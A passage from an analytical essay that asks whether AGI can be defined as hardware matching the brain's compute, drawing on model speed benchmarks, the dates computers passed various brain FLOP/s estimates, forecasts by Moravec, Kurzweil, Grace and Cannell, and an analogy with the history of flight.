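Most 2026 models are somewhat faster than Erdil's 50 tokens a second. These measurements from late 2026 come from the *LLM Leaderboard* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The last column is the company's combined score for ability.

| Model and effort setting | Tokens per second | Wait before the answer starts | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
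| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 89 | 152 seconds | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 94 | 627 seconds | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 78 | 11 seconds | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 67 | 348 seconds | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 50 | 2.6 seconds | 43 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 3.6 seconds | no score |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 0.6 seconds | no score |

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* explains that the speeds count only tokens that arrive after the model starts sending output. Models like these usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and much of it happens before the count begins. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 produces tokens a little faster than at its lowest but takes more than fifty times as long to begin answering. The answer itself then takes about five seconds. The extra time seems to help, since the model scores 59 at the highest setting and 35 at the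 lowest.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, both at maximum effort. They had the same score, but Astra used about 27,000 tokens per task and Fable about 78,000. The later leaderboard lists Astra at 67 tokens a second and Fable at 70. At those speeds, Astra would write for about seven minutes on an average task and Fable for about nineteen, nearly three times as long despite its slightly higher speed.

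Customers can sometimes pay for extra speed. In February 2026 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $225 per million output tokens on long inputs, compared with the normal price of $37.50. In Erdil's equations, a provider that wants to answer one customer faster has to use more chips for each request or share each chip among fewer customers, which may be why speed is expensive.

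### Could the hardware be much faster?

Several commenters on Erdil's post thought he had dismissed clock speed too quickly. One pointed out that it is a basic parameter of any circuit, because the same circuit takes exactly a thousand times longer with a clock a thousand times slower. Clock speeds are harder to compare between different designs, but they still indicate roughly what sort of machine each one is.

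The same commenter thought power density was a better basis for comparison. A high-end processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of chip, and a brain about 0.01. If engineers learned how to run the brain's computation in silicon, they could run it at a much higher power density, which normally allows a much higher speed. This is a reasonable argument about what hardware could eventually do, but like the rest of the proposal, it depends on knowing which computation to run, and nobody yet does.

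Wires also carry signals much faster than nerves do. An insulated nerve fibre conducts at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to travel ten centimetres through the brain. Signals in a wire travel at more than half the speed of light and cover the same distance in less than a nanosecond. Current AI systems lose much of this advantage. Erdil assumes that one GPU needs about a microsecond to pass a message to its neighbour. A signal in a wire could travel 150 metres in that time, so most of the delay must come from handling the message.

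Another commenter, who works on AI chips, described a machine without most of these delays. It would have a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in the network, much as the brain has a separate synapse. No circuit would have to wait for weights to arrive from memory, and each layer could run about a million times faster than a layer of neurons. He estimated that such a machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 to run a model the size of GPT-3.

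Erdil replied that a chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light would take so long to cross it that its clock could run at only about 300 kilohertz. The commenter answered that engineers would use thousands of small chips, each with its own clock, and assign groups of them to separate layers. But he did not expect anyone to build the machine, because slower hardware shared by many users earns more from the same silicon.

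Most of this disagreement is about hardware that doesn't exist. Erdil accepts that AI can think faster than people, but denies that a ratio of clock speeds proves it or can be used to work out how much faster. Another commenter agreed that dividing one gigahertz by 100 hertz was the wrong calculation, but still expected human-level AI to end up at least 10 to 100 times faster than people.

### A thousand copies or one fast copy

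Serial speed is how fast a system runs one chain of dependent steps, and throughput is how much work it does each second across all chains. A factory that takes a week to build a car can still turn out a thousand cars a week. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, measured both in 2026 for the model Qwen 3.5 397B. A single user received 163 tokens a second. With 256 requests running at once, the system finished 7.33 requests a second. If 256 requests were always running, each took about 35 seconds.

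Each of Cannell's thousand graphics chips has roughly a brain's FLOP/s but far too little memory for a brain-sized network, so the network's weights have to be spread over all thousand. At each step, every chip reads its share of the weights once, and it can use each part for many copies of the network before reading the next. An H100 can serve 300 requests in the time it takes to serve one for the same reason. A thousand copies therefore cost roughly as much to run as one.

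Cannell says the cluster can't use its thousand brains' worth of FLOP/s to run one copy a thousand times faster instead, because a single copy would still have to wait while every chip reads its weights, and most of the arithmetic units would be idle. He expects that a million chips could run a million copies, made up of a thousand different networks with a thousand copies of each, but that every copy would still think at about human speed.

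Erdil's formula for communication delays supports this, although the networks here are far larger than the ones he tested it on. Suppose the brain-sized network fills a thousand H100s and has 100 layers, with four exchanges of results in each layer. Each pass through the network takes about 42 milliseconds, 24 to read the weights and 18 for the exchanges. With ten thousand chips, a pass takes about 27 milliseconds because each chip has less to read. With a million chips, the reading takes almost no time, but the exchanges take 37 milliseconds, so a pass is slower than with ten thousand. Accounting for the amount of data in each exchange would add to these times.

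Cannell thinks a thousandfold speedup is physically possible, but only on hardware that puts memory and computation in the same place, as synapses do. He expects such hardware to come after the first AGI.

Whether a thousand copies are as useful as one fast copy depends on the work. Cannell considers them nearly as good for training, because a thousand copies that each learn for a month together collect about 80 years of experience. They could also answer a thousand customers at once. They would help much less with a long proof in which every step depends on the last. Bostrom makes the same distinction among machines beyond the human level. A "speed superintelligence" does what a human mind does but much faster, while a "collective superintelligence" is a large number of smaller minds that achieve more together.

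Even a very fast mind sometimes has to wait for the physical world. In the discussion of Erdil's post, the chip engineer imagined an AI that could do ten years of engine design in a day. Building the prototypes would take it a month and testing them another month, however many it built at once. Ten rounds would take 20 months, compared with a century for human engineers. That is a speedup of about 60 times, and faster thinking would hardly increase it.

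### Which speed the proposal needs

Thinking at human speed could mean matching a human's time per step, total work per second, or time to finish a task. Time per step is the easiest to rule out, because steps differ in size between systems. A processor may add two numbers in one clock tick, while a language model uses some hundred billion operations to produce a token. A calculator's steps are much faster than GPT-4's, but Erdil remarks that it isn't useful to call the calculator a faster thinker.

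Erdil prefers to compare total work per second. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and a model needs 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token, a machine with a brain's compute could in principle produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people. One commenter replied that a chip's FLOP/s is available for its owner to use, whereas the brain's figure is a guess about what happens inside it.

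More recent figures also show that this comparison is a poor guide to speed. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, the August 2026 version of that model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token and produces 78.1 tokens a second. At two operations per weight, one stream of text needs about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is less than a hundredth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a human brain, yet the model writes much faster than a person.

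If "at human speed" meant only total work per second, the phrase would add nothing to the proposal, because total work per second is the same thing as FLOP/s, which the proposal already requires. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest limiting an AI's operations per second to the human maximum so that it cannot think much faster than humans do. But a small network could stay within that limit and still run very fast.

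This leaves the time it takes to finish a task, which is what people usually mean when they say someone thinks quickly. The comparison only makes sense for tasks that both the machine and the person can do to about the same standard. One of Erdil's commenters suggested using the hardest of those tasks, since almost any computer will win on the easy ones. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* now lists time per task separately from tokens per second.

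By Erdil's account, a chess program on an ordinary PC in 1997 could play as well as the best human players, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think. If he is right, the PC was far faster than a brain in time per step but far slower in time to finish. Another participant doubted that extra time would have been enough, since a PC might have had only 16 megabytes of memory. In the same year, the supercomputer Deep Blue played at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without the extra time. A large cluster could also fall short of human speed. If it ran a thousand copies of a human-level system, each at a tenth of human speed, it would do the work of a hundred people, but no copy could keep up with a conversation.

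A chip's data sheet doesn't list how long a machine takes to finish a task, so someone has to choose a task, time the machine, and check that it did the task properly. A machine with as much compute as a brain but no useful software would never finish, so it would have no speed to compare with ours. Requiring human speed therefore means testing ability, and much of the appeal of defining AGI by compute was that nobody would have to design such a test.

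## When did hardware reach the level of a human brain?

If we drop the requirement of human speed and count only FLOP/s, the compute definition implies that AGI arrived when the first machine had as much compute as a brain. On most estimates of the brain, that happened years ago, but the date depends on the estimate and the kind of machine. Supercomputers passed 10^15 FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, in 2008, while gaming cards passed it only in 2025, and only in very low-precision arithmetic.

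### The crossing dates

The table shows when each kind of machine first passed five possible figures for the brain, with the precision of the arithmetic in brackets.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Largest supercomputer | Single data-centre chip | Consumer graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2002, Earth Simulator (64-bit) | 2016, Nvidia P100 (32-bit) | 2017, GTX 1080 Ti (32-bit) |
| 10^15 | 2008, Roadrunner (64-bit) | 2022, Nvidia H100 (8-bit) | 2025, RTX 5090 (4-bit) |
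| 10^17 | 2018, Summit (64-bit) | Not yet | Not yet |
| 10^19 | 2024, Aurora (mixed) | Not yet | Not yet |
| 10^21 | 2026, New Carlisle AI data centre (8-bit) | Not yet | Not yet |

The first three supercomputer dates come from the TOP500 lists, which have ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year since 1993. The lists record each machine's speed on HPL, a test that involves solving an enormous set of equations. The chip and card dates come from Nvidia's specifications, which give a theoretical maximum. A machine can fall well short of its maximum in practice. TOP500 (2026) lists the American supercomputer Aurora at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL, about half its theoretical maximum of 1.98 × 10^18.

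Precision is the number of bits a machine uses for each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Shorter numbers are easier to multiply and quicker to move, so a chip can process far more of them each second. An H100 performs up to about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers and 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers. If 32-bit precision were required, the H100 would move up to the first row of the table.

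Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s rarely specify a precision. Eight-bit precision seems fair for a machine that runs a neural network, since most of the largest AI training runs use it, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A detailed simulation of a cell's chemistry might well need higher precision.

Chip makers also quote a doubled speed, which applies only when half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. By that measure, the RTX 4090 reached 1.3 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits in 2022, three years before the date in the table. The table uses the ordinary speeds and leaves out the processors that Cerebras makes from whole silicon wafers.

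No supercomputer has come close to 10^19 in 64-bit arithmetic. China's LineShine still led TOP500's November 2026 list with 2.2 × 10^18, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives 1.96 × 10^19 as the total for all 500 machines. The 2024 date in the table comes from a different test, HPL-MxP, which lets a machine do most of the calculation at lower precision and then correct the answer. Aurora scored 1.06 × 10^19 on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel-powered Aurora supercomputer fails to dethrone AMD-powered Frontier on Top500 list, again*. LineShine has no graphics chips, which gain the most from low precision, and scored only 7.9 × 10^18.

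The largest machines are now AI data centres, whose owners rarely enter them for the TOP500. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate their computing power, measured in H100 equivalents. About 505,000 H100s provide 10^21 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 490,000 in late February 2026, just below that level, and that Amazon's New Carlisle site had 690,000 by 23 March. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has since reached 1,475,000, or about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

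Someone who defined AGI by compute and accepted Dettmers's figure of 1.075 × 10^21 would have to say that AGI arrived in March 2026. They would also have to assume that a whole data centre counts as one machine and that its theoretical maximum speed is its actual speed.

The number of brains' worth of compute in the world is as uncertain as the date. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch was tracking in November had the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. This is about 30 brains by Dettmers's figure, 30 million at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, and 3 billion at 10^13.

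HPL measures speed at dense arithmetic, so it may be the wrong test for a program that copies the brain's sparse wiring. Another benchmark, HPCG, depends much more on memory. Ferreira, in *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*, considers it a good match for common scientific work. LineShine also holds the HPCG record, at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of its HPL speed. On HPCG, supercomputers passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2018, ten years later than in the table, and have not yet reached 10^17.

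### Moravec's forecast

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, expressed his 10^14 estimate for the brain as 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The best supercomputers at the time reached a few million MIPS, and he expected those built a decade later to be more than powerful enough.

Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second early. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, so Grace (2015) used a formula from Sandberg and Bostrom to convert the figure to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which Japan's Earth Simulator passed in 2002. If each instruction counts as a full FLOP, the threshold is 10^14 FLOP/s, which IBM's BlueGene/L passed in 2005.

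Moravec also predicted, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, that machines costing about $1,000 would have the required hardware in the 2020s. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly $1,800 in 2022 dollars. In 2022 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, which performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32 bits, for $1,599. That price excludes the rest of the computer, but the forecast was still remarkably good for one made a quarter of a century ahead. Moravec had lost confidence in it by 2009. Grace quotes him as saying that price cuts had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

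Moravec wrongly thought that supercomputers were too valuable to be used for AI research, which would have to wait for cheap hardware. "Why tie up a rare $20 million dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", he asked, when millions of inexpensive humans were available? At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, more than two thousand times Moravec's $20 million. AI companies now buy so much hardware that scientific supercomputing is running short of it, according to ITPro. Only 27 machines on the November list were new, the fewest ever.

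### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, but he expected computers to reach it by about the same date. In 1999 he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and predicted that a $4,000 computer would match it by 2019. He expected this so soon because he believed that the growth of computing power was itself speeding up.

Hardware did not speed up enough to meet the forecast. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) counts it as a miss because $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $6,000 in 2019, and even an iMac Pro costing over $10,000 reached only about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The comparison is a little harsh, since graphics cards were much better value. In 2019, $6,000 could buy five Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards, which together reached about 5.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, but this was still more than thirty times slower than forecast.

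By 2005 Kurzweil had lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by around 2020. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 slightly late, in November 2011. An RTX 5090 has a list price of $1,999 and does about 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 4 bits, so $1,000 still buys less than a tenth of what Kurzweil expected by around 2020.

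Neither man treated these dates as the arrival of AGI. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil as saying that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the software was even more critical and expected it to come from studying the brain. Checking his hardware dates therefore doesn't test his forecast about software.

### When does a brain's worth of hardware cost as much as a worker?

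The first machine to match a human brain might cost billions of dollars, too much for anyone to use it to replace an office worker. Price parity is the point at which brain-equivalent hardware costs no more per hour than a person. Grace estimated when hardware would reach price parity, assuming a person costs $100 an hour.

In 2015 she put the price of hardware at about $10^-13 an hour for each FLOP/s. Her calculation for Moravec's brain was:

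3 × 10^13 FLOP/s × $10^-13 per hour = $3 per hour

This was already about thirty times cheaper than the worker. Over the long run, computing had become ten times cheaper roughly every four years, so a thirtyfold fall would have taken about six years, and the two would have cost the same in about 2009. Grace noted that if all this were right, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

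Larger estimates of the brain's computing power gave much later dates. Kurzweil's estimate was 10^16 FLOP/s, which cost $1,000 an hour in 2015, with parity due in about 2019. Grace used 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that the brain emulation workshop thought most plausible. These cost from $100,000 to $1 trillion an hour, and parity would come in 2027, 2043 and 2055, respectively.

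All these dates assume the four-year trend. AI Impacts later found that prices had recently been falling more slowly, by a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years. At that rate, hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate of the brain would fall to $100 an hour between 2025 and 2031, and hardware matching the 10^18 estimate would do so between 2045 and 2063.

Grace and Moravec also disagreed about what counts as affordable. Moravec thought that machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace pointed out that a $1,000 brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, while its work could earn several hundred times that. She thought somebody would build such a machine by the time its brain cost $1 million. This difference alone moves the date by a bit over a decade at the four-year rate.

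Epoch's construction costs allow a new version of the calculation. If we spread the $47 billion for Colossus 2 over its 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and a three-year life, we get:

$47 billion ÷ 1,475,000 ÷ 26,280 hours = about $1.20 per hour

Rent also has to cover electricity, staff, idle time and profit. The last column below assumes $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent, which is a guess because rents vary with the contract.

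| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents needed (8-bit) | Construction cost per hour | Cost per hour at $3 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.005 | Less than 1 cent | 1.5 cents |
| 10^15 | 0.5 | 60 cents | $1.50 |
| 10^17 | 50 | $60 | $150 |
| 10^19 | 5,000 | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| 10^21 | 505,000 | $600,000 | $1.5 million |

Hardware that matches the brain now costs about as much as a $100 worker if the brain performs roughly 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range. If the brain performs less than that, the hardware is already cheaper, by a factor of more than sixty at 10^15 FLOP/s. If the brain performs 10^19 FLOP/s, the hardware still costs at least sixty times as much as the worker.

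Computing power equal to Moravec's estimate of the brain now costs between 2 and 5 cents an hour, down from $3 in 2015. Most of that fall comes from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic, as an H100 does only about a thirtieth as many operations at 32 bits. At 32 bits, the price has fallen by a factor of only about two to five in eleven years. That is slightly slower than even the slow trend AI Impacts described, and the four-year trend would have cut the price by a factor of more than 500.

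### Adding memory

A machine also needs memory to store what it knows. Moravec charted brains and computers by both speed and memory. If the strength of each synapse takes one byte, a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses needs between 100 terabytes and a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). The one-byte figure is rough and excludes the list of connections between neurons, which could take several times more memory.

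For supercomputers, the memory requirement hardly changes the dates. The Earth Simulator had only about 10 terabytes of memory in 2002, so the date for 10^13 FLOP/s moves to about 2008, when machines with 100 terabytes appeared. Roadrunner was one of them, so the date for 10^15 FLOP/s doesn't move if 100 terabytes is enough. If a petabyte is needed, that date moves to 2011, with the K computer. Later machines in the table have enough memory for either figure.

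Clusters of AI chips can also meet the requirement. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a new American machine with more than 4,000 AMD MI355X chips. The chips have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.1 petabytes in total, and together they can do 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 8 bits. Lux entered the November list in only fourteenth place.

A single chip is still far from having enough memory. The MI355X has several times the 10^15 FLOP/s in the second row of the table, but it would take about 350 of them to hold 100 terabytes and about 3,500 to hold a petabyte. In 2016 the P100 had 16 gigabytes, so the memory on a leading chip grew eighteenfold in nine years. If that continued, one chip would hold 100 terabytes in about 2043 and a petabyte in about 2050. This trend is based on only two chips, but the memory requirement clearly moves the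 single-chip date for 10^15 FLOP/s from 2022 to decades away. Gaming cards are further behind, with 32 gigabytes on the RTX 5090.

The delay depends on storing every synapse separately, which Byrnes doesn't expect an AGI to need. He puts everything an adult brain has learned at no more than 100 gigabytes. The H100 of 2022 falls short of this with 80 gigabytes, but AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, has 192. By his estimate, the memory requirement delays the single-chip date by about a year.

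## Why might enough compute be enough?

By most estimates of the brain's computing power, the largest computers surpassed it years ago without becoming intelligent. Human-level compute is therefore not enough by itself to be AGI in the ordinary sense of the term. But there are serious arguments that compute matters more than anything else, and that whatever else AGI requires will follow fairly soon once researchers have plenty of it.

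### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain does a finite amount of work each second, and it is generally intelligent. If thinking is a kind of computation, then at least one program produces general intelligence using no more compute than a brain does. We can draw this conclusion without knowing anything about the program.

The limits of the argument are easier to see in symbols. Let C_min be the least compute any possible program would need, C_brain the compute a brain uses, and C_known the compute needed by the best program anyone knows how to write.

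C_min ≤ C_brain

C_min ≤ C_known

The brain establishes the first line, and the second is true by definition. A brain-sized computer could be an AGI today only if C_known is no larger than C_brain, and neither line shows whether it is. C_known might be a thousand times C_brain, or there might be no known program that would work on any machine.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that a computer matching his estimate of the brain's computing power "may be programmed" to think like a human. His point was that a general-purpose computer can run any program that fits within its speed and memory. Such a machine would have the capacity to think like a human, but it would still need the right program.

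Defenders of the argument can also apply it to the search for the program. Evolution found one without understanding anything, so the search must be finite too. In an exchange with Robin Hanson, Moravec guessed that evolution needed no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including all the failures, and said that engineers had already covered a lot of the same ground. But this limit is very loose. If each experiment took only as much computation as a honey bee's life (about 10^17 operations, on an estimate given below), Colossus 2 would need about a million years to repeat them all, so engineers would have to search far more efficiently than evolution did, which they presumably can.

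### Did AI research stall for want of computers?

Moravec begins his case that software follows hardware by observing that the typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, while computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful. Funding fell, the number of research groups grew, and laboratories used falling prices to buy more machines instead of faster ones. A 1 MIPS computer was a shared machine costing millions of dollars in the 1960s and a $10,000 workstation on one researcher's desk by the mid-1980s.

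After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to solve long-standing problems. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built letter-shape detectors at 10 MIPS, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

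Chess offers a rough comparison with the rest of AI research. Computer companies liked the publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines, so chess programs did not spend thirty years at 1 MIPS. The programs' playing strength rose steadily from the 1950s until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Moravec attributes this rise to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

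Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held the opposite view. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls McCarthy writing that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's examples were chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought progress there depended on processing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Progress on fast computers in the first kind of field is no evidence about the second.

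Acquiring knowledge is now partly a matter of having enough compute. In 1998, it was a good objection that language understanding seemed to need a vast stock of knowledge that somebody would have to encode. That objection looks weaker now because GPT-3 got much of that knowledge by training on text, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which human-level AI needs a million times the power of a basic workstation, and the power that a dollar buys doubles every year. A thousand researchers with basic workstations would have the necessary hardware in year 20. If the same budget paid for 125 researchers with computers eight times as powerful, they would have it in year 17. Ten researchers with a supercomputer each would have it in year 14.

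He did not think the ten would succeed, because they could not do enough trial and error in the time they had. Many advances depend on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He also conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, something other than hardware would hold them back. He claimed that computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time. This is weaker than claiming that software arrives automatically, and it leaves open what would happen once computing power became abundant.

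Moravec was similarly cautious about dates. He expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s, but according to the subtitle of his *Rise of the Robots*, robot brains will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He therefore left room for two decades or more between the hardware and the AI.

### How much of the credit belongs to hardware?

Carl Shulman, who has written extensively about AI forecasting, made a more general version of the argument in an online comment replying to Yudkowsky, who had dismissed forecasts based on the brain's compute. Shulman noted that the compute used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour had grown by only a few. He thought that, on plausible ways of dividing the credit, growth in hardware explains more of the progress than growth in labour. He would ideally forecast using compute, labour and time together, but give the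 most weight to compute because it changes the most.

One reader replied that software can improve even when the amount of labour stays constant. If the same hundred researchers make ten discoveries a year, they will have made two hundred after twenty years. So algorithms can improve enormously even if the number of researchers grows slowly. The reader also asked whether any reasonable amount of extra compute would let ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

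Experiments that Paul Christiano commissioned provide some more evidence from chess. He compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern one. Using the modern program, somebody could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on compute, whereas running the old program on modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. By this measure, hardware contributed much more than software to progress in computer chess.

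Christiano then reversed the question and asked what it would take to reach the standard of 2015. By this measure, software looks far more important, because the old program can hardly reach that standard with any amount of compute. Both results are correct, because more compute improves an old algorithm only up to a point, while a newer one keeps improving for longer. Hardware supplies most of the growth, but only as long as researchers keep finding algorithms that can use it.

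Shulman's argument still holds, because he never claimed that hardware is enough by itself. If researchers usually find a suitable algorithm within a few years of getting the hardware for it, then when the hardware arrives is a good guide to when the ability will. He thought Moravec's methods had held up well for such a difficult problem, although AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts.

### Cannell's model of brains and networks

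In 2022 Cannell proposed that the abilities of the best brains and neural networks are roughly proportional to the compute they have used in learning:

performance ∝ P = C × T

C is the amount of computation in one step, and T is the number of steps in training. P therefore measures training compute, whereas the proposal is about the compute used to run a system. For an animal, Cannell calculates P by multiplying the number of synapses by 100 steps a second and by the number of seconds the animal takes to mature. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, so its P is about 10^17.

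He listed seventeen systems in order of P, including these:

| System | P (operations) | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | Lives as a worm |
| DQN | 4 × 10^15 | Plays Atari games |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | Lives as a bee |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | Classifies images |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | Plays Go at a professional level |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Ambushes, plays, explores |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Uses tools, plans |
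| VPT | 5 × 10^22 | Plays Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Handles many language tasks |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | Human language |
| Human brain | 10^25 | General intelligence |

Cannell extended the trend in training compute and concluded that AI would match ravens between 2016 and 2024 and humans between 2026 and 2032. After allowing for ways his model could fail, he gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy gives a much later forecast, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*.

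The forecast assumes that the human brain has no special ingredient. Cannell argues that it is an ordinary primate brain made larger and trained for longer, with the same main parts as other mammals' brains, and that our ancestors had too little time to evolve a new design. Once they could pass on knowledge through language, each generation could learn from all earlier ones. That would explain why people have technology and chimpanzees don't, even if both have the same basic brain design.

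Whales are a difficult case for Cannell. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person and matures somewhat faster, so its P should be about the same as ours. He explains the difference in intelligence by saying that the open ocean offers little to learn from and few chances to use tools. He may be right, but then intelligence depends on what the brain learns from as well as on P.

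The human figure also depends on a choice about firing rates. Cannell accepts that synapses are active only about once a second on average. Counting only that activity, 2 × 10^14 synapses over 10^9 seconds (about thirty years) gives 2 × 10^23 operations, slightly less than it took to train GPT-3. He reaches 10^25 by counting each of the brain's sparse operations as about a hundred of the dense operations that chips do. The conversion is reasonable, but without it the model would have put human-level AI in 2020.

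#### The Minecraft agent and the cat

Cannell's ranking relies on his own judgment of how animals compare with programs. One of the programs is VPT, which OpenAI trained on 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, then improved through trial and error with rewards. Cannell first wrote that VPT played as well as expert humans. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who helped organize a Minecraft contest for AI systems, called this "wildly false", and Cannell changed it to the narrower claim that VPT could craft diamond tools.

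Shah also rated VPT well below a cat. He doubted that the same method and budget would produce a program that could handle everything a cat handles, because simulated worlds are much less varied than the real one. He also wasn't convinced that VPT could plan or solve puzzles, since it might only have memorized the strategies human players use most.

Cannell answered that many housecats see little beyond the inside of one house, and that people also learn Minecraft from videos. He added that nobody could train a cat to craft a diamond pickaxe, even with its brain wired into the game. Shah conceded that the comparison made more sense if instincts accounted for much of what a cat can do, because P excludes them.

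Neither of them could settle the matter, because no test exists that both a cat and VPT could take. The problem is worse for language models, which can explain how to build a nest but have never had to find food. The forecasting model's prediction of raven-level AI by 2024 can't really be checked, and its apparently good fit to past systems depends on rankings like that of VPT against a cat.

#### The model in 2026

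The hardware side of the forecast has held up well. At its theoretical maximum speed, Colossus 2 can perform 10^25 operations, Cannell's figure for a human lifetime, in about an hour. A three-month training run on the whole machine at a third of that speed would use more than 700 times as many. Cannell also calculated that replacing half of the American workforce would take about 60 million chips like the H100, one per worker, and thought Nvidia might be selling enough by around 2028. The data centres that Epoch AI tracks already have the equivalent of about a quarter of that number, though whether one chip can do one worker's job depends on the software.

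The evidence gives less support to the idea that performance follows training compute. Claude Opus 5.5 scores much higher on the Artificial Analysis index when it reasons for longer before answering. Training compute can't explain that difference, because the model is the same and P does not include the computation it does while answering.

The forecast has six years left. Cannell described P as a constraint and expected some new algorithms to be necessary, so he can accept that a machine with a human lifetime's worth of compute may fail. But he thought that projects with several orders of magnitude more were unlikely to be short of compute. If projects on that scale still haven't produced AGI by 2032, the most likely explanation will be that lack of compute was never the main obstacle.

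### What the history of flight suggests

Kokotajlo also uses the comparison of brains with birds to answer people who doubt that AGI is near because the brain is complicated and poorly understood. The Wright brothers' contemporaries did not understand how buzzards soar without flapping, but nobody needed to understand that to build an aeroplane.

To build an aeroplane, engineers needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Kokotajlo guessed that this was the key variable, and that aeroplanes arrived soon after engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. He then hired a researcher to collect figures for historical engines. They showed that engines had improved steadily and that powered flight arrived at about the time they matched muscle. He concludes that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who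 invented it.

Kokotajlo suggests that the key variables for AI are the size of a network and how long it trains. The corresponding milestone is a network as large as a human brain that trains for as long as a human lifetime. He argues that a working design is easier to find with more power to spare, because cruder designs will do. He doesn't claim that making a bad design bigger will make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

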